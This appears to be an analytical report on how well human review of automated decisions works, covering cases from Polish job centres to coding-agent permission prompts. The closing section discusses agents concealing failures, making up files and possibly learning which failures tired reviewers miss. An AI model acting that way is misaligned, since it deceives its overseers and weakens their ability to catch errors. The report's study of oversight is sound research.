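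| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The provider for the design, the deployer for the reviewers | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Probably no breach, if the design and staffing were adequate |
| California's SB 947 | The employer | A civil penalty of $500 per violation, and possibly damages in court | Probably no breach, if the reviewer properly corroborated the output |

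Oddly, a person may have fewer rights under Article 22 of the GDPR if a bank employee carelessly but genuinely decides to refuse her than if a machine alone refuses her. She could still complain about inaccurate data or discrimination under other rules.

In California, the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reports that legislators dropped a clause that would have let workers themselves sue for damages under it. For a large company, a $500 penalty is probably less than the cost of a careful investigation, so whether the law deters violations may depend on the punitive damages and legal fees it also allows.

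The AI Act does not give injured people a general right to compensation, so they must rely on other laws. A new EU Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, treats software as a product. In the EU, this removes one of the obstacles British patients face when they try to sue a software company. The directive covers harms such as injury and property damage, but not the loss of a job or a loan.

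None of these rules stops an employer from disciplining the reviewer, as happened in Detroit. Reviewers in licensed professions may also face personal claims for negligence. California's hospital law could add to that risk, because it protects doctors' judgement from replacement and so makes them the obvious people to blame when that judgement is wrong. Green would not give reviewers complete immunity, but he thinks their accountability should depend on whether the agency should have used the algorithm at all, and whether it could reasonably expect anyone to provide the oversight it asked for.

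## What happened where human review was required?

Reviewers let through many of an automated system's errors when they had only seconds per case or little information beyond what the system showed them. Child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania and nurses in North Carolina did better, and both groups had information that their software lacked. The evidence varies in quality. Researchers observed the London case directly, while the main claims about the insurer Cigna are still before the courts.

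### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a scoring tool to sort unemployed people. A clerk asked each person a fixed set of questions, which *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* calls a computer-based interview, and the software assigned one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third, which reduced their chances of getting help.

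Officially the tool only advised the clerk, who could change the result. Clerks did so in 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a report for the digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon. The report attributes this to lack of time, fear of how supervisors would react, and a belief that the computer was objective. Panoptykon says the report used statistics from 100 labour offices as well as interviews with officials and unemployed people.

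Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded many unemployed people from employment programmes and left them no right of appeal. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the tool in the Constitutional Court, arguing that parliament should have specified in law what data the tool could use. The court agreed in 2018, and the government decided to scrap the tool. The case was about who had the authority to write the rules, so the judges did not have to decide whether the clerks' review worked.

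### What does an override rate of 0.58% mean?

A low override rate could mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping the tool's outputs or that the tool is nearly always right. The rate depends on how often the tool is wrong, what share of its errors reviewers catch, and how often they override correct outputs.

override rate = (error rate × catch rate) + ((1 − error rate) × false alarm rate)

Three invented job centres each review 10,000 profiles and override 58 of them. I assume that each override either corrects a wrong profile or makes a right one wrong.

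| Job centre | Wrong profiles before review | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Wrong profiles after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, careful clerks | 60 | 97% | 0% | 2 |
| Poor tool, inattentive clerks | 2,000 | 2.9% | 0% | 1,942 |
| Poor tool, clerks who override at random | 2,000 | 0.58% | 0.58% | about 2,035 |

The override rate is the same in all three cases, but review removes nearly every error in the first and makes results slightly worse in the third. A high override rate is also hard to interpret, because clerks who often disagree with a tool may be correcting it or acting on their own prejudices.

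In the Polish government's own evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. That makes it hard to believe that clerks left the profiles unchanged because they thought highly of them, though a clerk can find a tool useless and still agree with most of its results. The official count of overrides could also miss some disagreement, because a clerk who thought a profile was wrong might have re-entered the answers until the software produced a better one, which would not have been recorded as an override.

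To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know which profiles were wrong. That is difficult even in principle, because "employment potential" has no obvious correct value to compare a profile with.

### Facial recognition on London's streets

Facial recognition is easier to check, because police can stop someone and identify them. London's Metropolitan Police tested the technology at ten events between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned passers-by, and software compared their faces with a watchlist. When it reported a match, officers in a control room, usually a van, had to compare the two images and decide whether the match was credible. Fussey and Murray observed the last six events and describe them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019).

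The software produced 42 alerts that could be analysed. Officers rejected 16 and tried to stop the person flagged in each of the other 26. They lost four people in the crowd and checked the identity of the other 22. The software had matched 14 of those incorrectly and eight correctly.

If all 16 rejected alerts were false, officers caught 16 of the 30 false alerts with known outcomes, or 53%. The real figure may be lower, because nobody checked who the people in the rejected alerts were. Either way, officers were far from the near-total deference that the Polish figure suggests, but they still stopped nearly two innocent people for every correct match.

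The officers also became more sceptical with practice, and perhaps better at judging alerts. At the first two events they accepted all five alerts that could be analysed, and all five were wrong. They first rejected an alert midway through the third event, when the software had matched a passer-by to a much older woman, and rejections became more frequent after that. Early briefings may have encouraged them to defer to the software. Officers heard at every briefing that they must use their own judgement, but at one they also heard that the software was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

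Officers had very little time to judge a match. At the Stratford events, the officers who made the stops stood close to the cameras, so a matched person walked past them within seconds of the alert. Standing further back would have given the control room more time to think, but made it easier to lose people. During one event in Soho, the radio and tablets failed, and an officer ran out of the van after a man whom the software had wrongly matched. When officers later had time to compare the images, they found important differences.

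Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Officers in the van sometimes radioed a description to colleagues on the street while they were still deciding, and those colleagues tried to stop the person every time. At the last event, in Romford, the officers adopted a policy of intervening if those in the van disagreed.

A second reviewer can also make things worse, as happened in Romford. As an extra check, the police gave officers on the street handheld devices that received each alert at the same time as the team in the van, along with weaker matches that the team never saw. But the street officers never rejected a stop that the team wanted, and they frequently stopped people whom the team had decided to leave alone. The EU AI Act's two-person rule requires both reviewers to confirm a match, but in Romford one reviewer's decision was enough for a stop.

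Street officers decided on their own to make at least five stops that day. Two led to the arrest of wanted people, including one whose match staff in the van had judged not credible. The other three people stopped were innocent. One was a 14-year-old in school uniform, whom five plain-clothes officers surrounded and led by the wrists to a side street. He was visibly distressed.

The Metropolitan Police saw a draft of the report and chose not to use its right of reply. After publication it attacked the findings, according to *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019). The force preferred to count errors per face scanned, and Sky News reported at the time that the force put this rate at about 1 in 1,000. That rate is compatible with Fussey and Murray's figures, because when cameras scan thousands of faces to find a handful of wanted people, a low error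 rate per face can still mean that most of the alerts are false, and the officer in the van sees only the alerts.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

Most of the people whom London police wrongly stopped lost a few minutes. In the United States, *The Washington Post* had identified at least eight people by January 2025 whom police wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match. The newspaper found that officers often skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi.

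One of the eight was Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. Software had matched an old police photograph of her to video footage, and the victim then picked her photograph from a line-up. The line-up was a weak human check because it was not independent of the software. Facial recognition searches for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness shown the result is likely to make the same mistake as the software. Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigative work rather than the technology, much as his predecessor had after the earlier Detroit arrest that Green describes.

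The eight known cases show that a detective with days to investigate can fail too, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. We can't calculate an error rate from them, because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many false matches they discarded.

### Did Cigna's doctors read the claims they denied?

Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum, alleged that this review was a formality at Cigna. A system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna considers it appropriate. Former employees said that doctors signed the resulting denials in batches without opening a patient's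 file. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

According to internal documents the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases.

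Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told the reporters that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody is denied care. In the lawsuit that followed, it defended itself more fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which each side sets out its case. Cigna says there that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, and that its medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before they approve a denial. In a separate filing, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

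Even if Cigna is right about all this, the doctors had little information. The items it lists come from the claim form and Cigna's own policy, and do not include the patient's medical records. A doctor who sees only the codes the software compared can confirm that they don't match, but has little chance of learning that the patient needed the test anyway.

A denial issued this way was not necessarily wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that it identified claims the company had a right to deny. If the list of approved combinations is accurate, it matters little whether a doctor signs off. But the list was wrong in at least one case. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying the patient had no documented deficiency, although the test had shown one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision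 seven months after the test.

Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so most wrong denials would never come to light. In a letter to Cigna that ProPublica reported, Congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited an overturn rate of about 80% for denials of treatment that needs approval in advance. She thought PxDx denials might be wrong about as often. That is possible, but the two kinds of decision differ enough that the comparison is only suggestive.

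Cost made careful review unlikely at Cigna. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way, with a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars. Before adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. The savings come to about $135 per denial, so properly reviewing each one would probably have cost more than it saved.

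Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, with mixed results so far. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found that PxDx had never reviewed claims from three of the six named plaintiffs, and dismissed their challenges to its use. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. But according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he let other plaintiffs argue that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly, given its own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

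Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The filing also mentions a parallel case in Connecticut. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the California court to let them represent 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). No court has yet ruled on how carefully the doctors reviewed claims.

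The defendants in the California case are Cigna companies, not the doctors who signed. Patients paid the bills, and the company has taken most of the blame. If the allegations are true, the oversight was nominal but there was no moral crumple zone, as with the bank clerk in the first section.

### Dismissed Uber drivers in Amsterdam

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged signs of fraud, so they lost their income from the app. The drivers argued that these were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that a specialist team had reviewed each case. A lower Dutch court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated some of the decisions as automated, finding that the human involvement in them had been little more than symbolic.

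The judges noted that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review". The ruling therefore shows that Uber failed to prove its review was genuine, but not how long the reviewers spent, how often they disagreed with the software, or how many honest drivers they cleared.

### Patriot crews with a minute to decide

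During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. They killed both airmen in a British Tornado on 23 March and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but nobody was hurt.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew believed it was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had no independent way to tell that the system was wrong. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working, and the battery's communications were poor. The inquiry also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on identifying false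 alarms. It thought that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, identified three main failings. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft performed badly, crews had a poor picture of what was in the sky, and Patriot was designed to operate largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control.

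It also pointed out that Patriot faced only nine ballistic missiles in the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With about 60 Patriot units watching the sky, there were millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. A crew that trusted the system would nearly always be right, but even a tiny error rate could lead to deaths.

The board's report also contains the best defence of the automation. The board credited Patriot with success against the missiles it engaged, and Patriot's designers had prepared it for heavy attacks that would leave no time for human judgement. Asking crews to deliberate longer might have saved the Tornado, but the delay could get people killed if the next radar track really is a missile.

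John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, thinks adding a human veto would not solve the problem by itself. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that the Army automated the system without working out what its operators would need to know. Crews practised routine drills, which did not teach them to judge when the software was wrong. He also doubts that people can stay alert through long, uneventful supervision, a doubt Bainbridge had raised about control rooms. In his view, effective supervision requires more expertise than the manual job did. If so, the Army could not save on training by automating.

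### Allegheny County's call screeners

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores reports of child abuse and neglect from 1 to 20, based on the family's records. A call screener sees the score and decides whether the county should investigate. The county investigates the highest-scoring reports by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide otherwise.

For a time, a technical fault fed the tool incorrect data, so it displayed some wrong scores. The accident worked like a test with planted errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

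This is much more informative than the override rate alone. A screener who overrode scores at random, or who ignored the tool, would have departed from right and wrong scores about equally often. The researchers also found that screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool.

Screeners probably noticed the errors because they had other information. They heard the caller's account, which the tool did not use, and could look through the family's records themselves. A score of 19 for a family with hardly any history would look odd to someone who had just read the file.

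But the study treats the recalculated score as correct, and that score is only a prediction. A screener who departed from a miscalculated score was therefore not necessarily right about the child. The errors also came from a data fault, which may be easier to spot than a bias built into the model.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared four years of screeners' decisions with what the tool alone would have decided. The county investigated reports about Black and white children at rates that differed by 9%, whereas the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20%. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the screeners made better decisions, and their effect on accuracy was less clear. By contrast, the Italian and German professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one. They encountered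 their system in an experiment, whereas the screeners had several years to learn their tool's weaknesses.

### The nurses behind a sepsis warning tool

In 2018 Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced Sepsis Watch, which estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team monitored the results on a tablet and called the emergency doctor about high-risk patients. The doctor then decided on treatment.

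Elish studied the project with Elizabeth Anne Watkins in *Repairing Innovation* (2020). From interviews and observation, they concluded that the tool worked in practice because of what the nurses did around it. The software's scores came without explanations, so a nurse would read the patient's chart before calling the doctor. She also had to judge when to interrupt a busy doctor and how to raise the subject without seeming to question the doctor's competence. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and point out that the usual measures of a tool's performance do not include it.

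This is a different kind of success from Allegheny County's. Elish and Watkins show how the nurses made a warning system usable, but they did not measure how many false alerts the nurses filtered out or whether more patients survived because of the nurses' work. The finding matters because an organisation that didn't notice this work might cut the nurses' hours and credit the software with their contribution. The study also supports the AIhub commentary's complaint that accident reports overlook the corrections people make every day.

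### What did the successful reviewers have?

The table compares the cases on four conditions. Uber is missing because its reviewers' working conditions were never established.

| Reviewers | Time per case | Information beyond the system's own | Authority to disagree | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish clerks | Short, by their own account | What the person told them | Yes | Possible trouble with a supervisor |
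| London police | Often seconds | Their own view of the two faces | Yes | Perhaps letting a wanted person go |
| Cigna doctors | 1.2 seconds on average, which Cigna disputes | Little beyond codes and policy | Yes | Slower work, visible on a scorecard |
| Patriot crew (Tornado) | About a minute | Almost none | Yes | Perhaps their own lives |
| Allegheny screeners | Long enough to take a call and check records | Caller's account and family records | Yes, sometimes with approval | Having to persuade a supervisor |
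| Duke nurses | Long enough to read a chart | Patient's chart and contact with doctors | Over whether and how to call | Perhaps missing a case of sepsis |

Time and independent information distinguish the reviewers who succeeded better than formal authority does. All of them could disagree with the system, and the Allegheny screeners were less free to do so than Cigna's doctors, because some of the screeners' overrides needed approval. Reviewers need both time and information, since a doctor can't use a patient's file without time to open it. The Polish clerks are a partial exception because they met each person face to face, but the interview that could have told them more was also the procedure for filling in the tool's questions.

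It is less clear that the consequences of disagreeing matter. They were serious for the Patriot crew and apparently modest for the Polish clerks, yet both went along with the system. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed Allegheny County's screeners and found that they too felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the tool, but still overrode wrong scores.

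The consequences reviewers face for agreeing with the system may be just as important. A Duke nurse who passed on a poor alert had to deal with an irritated doctor, so she had her own reason to check the chart first. When a Cigna doctor approved a wrong denial, the patient got the bill, and the company expected to hear nothing more in 95% of cases.

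## Do people review the AI agent actions they approve?

People approve nearly every action a coding agent asks to take, and many barely look at the request. In one experiment, paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands that appeared in their approval requests. The company that ran the experiment sells the agent and wanted to replace those requests. The result also doesn't show how well an expert would do on a familiar system. But independent researchers have also found that many users skim the requests or turn them off.

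### How a coding agent asks for permission

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and changes software. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent carries it out in steps, choosing each one based on earlier results. The AI company Anthropic sells a coding agent called Claude Code. When Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode* in March 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each command or file change before it went ahead. The user could also reject the action or tell the program to stop asking about actions of that kind.

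Even a small task can take many steps. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a payment form that rejects valid card numbers. The agent installs a library, edits four files and runs the tests after each edit. One edit breaks something else, so the agent undoes it and runs the tests twice more. If each action needs approval, the developer gets 12 requests for this task, and may set several such tasks in a day.

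Approval requests often contain little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Even a careful user can't tell what the command will do without opening the script.

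That study examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval prompts, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative; some reports had both problems. Like accident reports, these reports can't show how often users stop an agent in time.

### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

Anthropic reported in a March post that users approve 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which suggests that many users approve requests reflexively.

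People may well review the actions they approve, but the approval rate alone can't show whether they do, just as the override rate couldn't for the Polish clerks. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer bad proposals, or the people who rejected the most may have switched to another mode.

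Users are much more critical of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do, and reject 39% of them. However, people can reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different approach, so 39% isn't a sensible target for the rejection rate of individual commands.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with requests turned off. The 97% figure covers only the requests that users still received.

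In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

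These are self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are. But 76.6% also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If that is true, a high approval rate could be fine, because users would be approving harmless requests quickly and saving their attention for the few that matter. Testing this requires showing users a dangerous request and seeing whether they approve it.

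### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To test whether people review the agent actions they approve, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment the vendor had prepared, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but approving it did not run anything dangerous.

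The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with approval fatigue, a decline in attention after repeated requests for approval. An automated checker, which Anthropic wanted to use in place of user approval, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Its catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

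Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while the tester blocked six that the checker allowed. The other figures in the table come from subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If commands had to get past both the checker and the tester, 943 commands would have been stopped instead of 937. The human review would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

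If the testers' errors had been independent of the checker's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that it allowed, or about 16. They caught six, and chance is unlikely to explain a shortfall of that size. The commands that the checker allowed may have looked more harmless to people too.

The table doesn't show exactly what a person would add to the checker in practice, because people and the checker judged the commands separately. A person who saw only the requests the checker had allowed would have fewer to read, which might help, but dangerous requests would be even rarer, which probably wouldn't help.

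A rough calculation suggests that many of the testers missed dangerous commands because they weren't reading them. The reviewer in the earlier worked example, with a d′ of 2, would catch about 55% of dangerous actions while rejecting 3% of harmless ones. Anthropic doesn't give the testers' false alarm rate, but if they rejected harmless requests about as often as ordinary users reject requests, a wish to avoid false alarms can't explain a catch rate as low as 13.6%. In that case, either they were very bad at recognising "clearly dangerous" commands, which seems unlikely for people who test software for a living, or they weren't paying much attention.

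### How much weight can the experiment bear?

Anthropic had a commercial reason to want this result. It published the experiment on 7 August 2026 in a post announcing that new sessions on several plans would use the checker by default from 14 August. The post also says that customers who use the checker produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. The numbers may still be right, but Anthropic chose the comparison, and nobody independent has repeated it.

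The testers also had less reason to be careful than real developers do, because they were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing from a deleted folder. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Every session also contained a dangerous command, whereas a developer might go weeks without seeing one, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. It isn't obvious which of these effects is larger.

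Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell whether everyone catches about one in seven dangerous commands or whether one tester in seven is careful and catches nearly all of them. The difference matters to an employer, who could look for careful reviewers only in the second case.

The fall from 17% to 5% is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor decided when the dangerous command would appear. Testers who got through more than 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. If so, part of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue.

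Some data from real use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. But users chose their own mode, and people who use different modes may give the agent different kinds of work.

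People reviewed actions much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money or sending messages. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action individually, some relied on an automated review, and some set rules in advance for when the agent should act, ask or refuse.

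The people who approved each action blocked 20 percentage points more of the overreach than those who set rules. Yan's published totals imply that the approvers blocked roughly 60% of it. Automated review, using a different system from Anthropic's, blocked about 14 points more than the rules did.

They did much better than Anthropic's testers because they had only 18 decisions to make, nearly 40% of the actions were ones they should have blocked, and the prompts described consequences in plain language. Even in these close to ideal conditions, people allowed around two in five of the unwanted actions. The group that set rules still had to make decisions, because they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. People approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in that group.

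### Are expert reviewers any better?

Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle whether experts on a system would catch more dangerous actions, because its participants were professional testers with no special knowledge of the system. An expert may know that a certain folder contains the only copy of a customer's records, and so recognise a danger that others would miss. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught their software's errors for much the same reason.

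But this kind of knowledge helps only someone who reads the request. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the testers' main problem was probably attention, and experts get bored too. In the studies of rare targets, professionals weren't reliably better than novices. So I expect experts to do poorly if they click through 100 requests a day, and much better if they examine three important ones. Researchers haven't tested either prediction on AI agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that it's also unclear whether people who check an agent's code thoroughly give its requests the same attention.

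Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It conceded in its March post that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the automated checker is "arguably a regression". In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. So the 13.6% figure applies best to people who approve requests in the usual way, and doesn't show the limit of what human review can achieve.

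### Do experienced users watch instead of approving?

Users can supervise an agent by approving each action, or by letting it work and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code rely more on the second method.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
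| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops. New users in the first row have had fewer than 50 sessions, and experienced users about 750.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in users' strategy. New users check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. The company concludes that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It thinks it matters more whether people are in a position to intervene.

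This may be right, but the data don't show that experienced users are better at preventing harm. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate did nearly double, but experienced users still left more than nine turns in ten uninterrupted. Anthropic acknowledges that they may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

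In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stopped the agent to give it missing technical information or correct it (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Other users had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of these users seem to have been managing the agent's work.

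Interrupting an agent works only if the harm takes time or can be undone. A developer who notices a bad edit after a minute can restore the old file, but can't take back an email the agent has already sent to a customer. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its wider platform appear irreversible, so monitoring is a reasonable approach to most work. A person or an automated system has to check the irreversible actions before they happen.

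### When agents write code faster than people can read it

Even if nobody checks an agent's actions, a colleague may review its code before it goes into the product. Programmers submit a change as a pull request, which someone else can comment on, approve or send back. A pull request gives people more time to review than a permission prompt does, but agents can produce more code than reviewers have time to read.

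*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI had written about 90% of new pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

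The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The table converts these percentages into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the increase.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a human, with comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human without comment | 50 | 146 |
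| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

Reviewers together commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but output grew so much faster that the number no human reviewed rose ninefold. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written with AI were as likely as the others to get a human review, and they received slightly more comments.

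The company filled the gap with automated reviewers, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not seem to lead to more bug fixes. This could mean that the missing human reviews had not been catching much, that the automated reviews replaced them well, or that the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and do not show whether the code will be hard to maintain.

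One company that gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools can't represent the whole industry. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI, and its results are more mixed. Humans typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors accounted for much of it. Reviewers' comments per line of code declined for every type of pull request.

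### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the situation will get worse because "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply Bainbridge's point about fading skill and awareness to people who delegate their work to agents, then add a new argument about training. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users disapprove of their actions. If tired users approve work they haven't read, training may reward agents for producing whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out awkward details. Users would then find it even harder to notice problems.

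Some steps in this argument have much better support than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Heavy use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs | Some evidence, mostly from other kinds of work |
| Repeated requests wear down attention | Fairly good evidence within a single session |
| Developers treat approval as a sign of success | Common practice, though how much it shapes any particular agent is unclear |
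| Careless approvals train agents to produce work that is easier to approve | Conjecture |
| Agents learn which failures a reviewer will miss | Conjecture |

The evidence for skill loss is mostly indirect. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it didn't test whether they became worse at spotting errors. The decline in Anthropic's experiment isn't evidence of skill loss either, because it happened within a session, and testers who tire of clicking may recover by the next day.

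The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call it only "potential". They point to research showing that users prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them, so training on users' preferences could make an agent more pleasing but less accurate. They also cite tests in which agents concealed failures, for instance by making up files. But neither finding shows that careless approvals caused an agent to become harder to oversee. Testing that would require training two similar agents, one on careful approvals and one on careless ones, and comparing how many of their errors people caught.

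Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts while the user is still trying to follow its plan. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. This is a fair answer to the analogy, but it doesn't show that the effects are large. Experienced Claude Code users have clearly changed how they supervise, though we don't know whether the change makes them safer.

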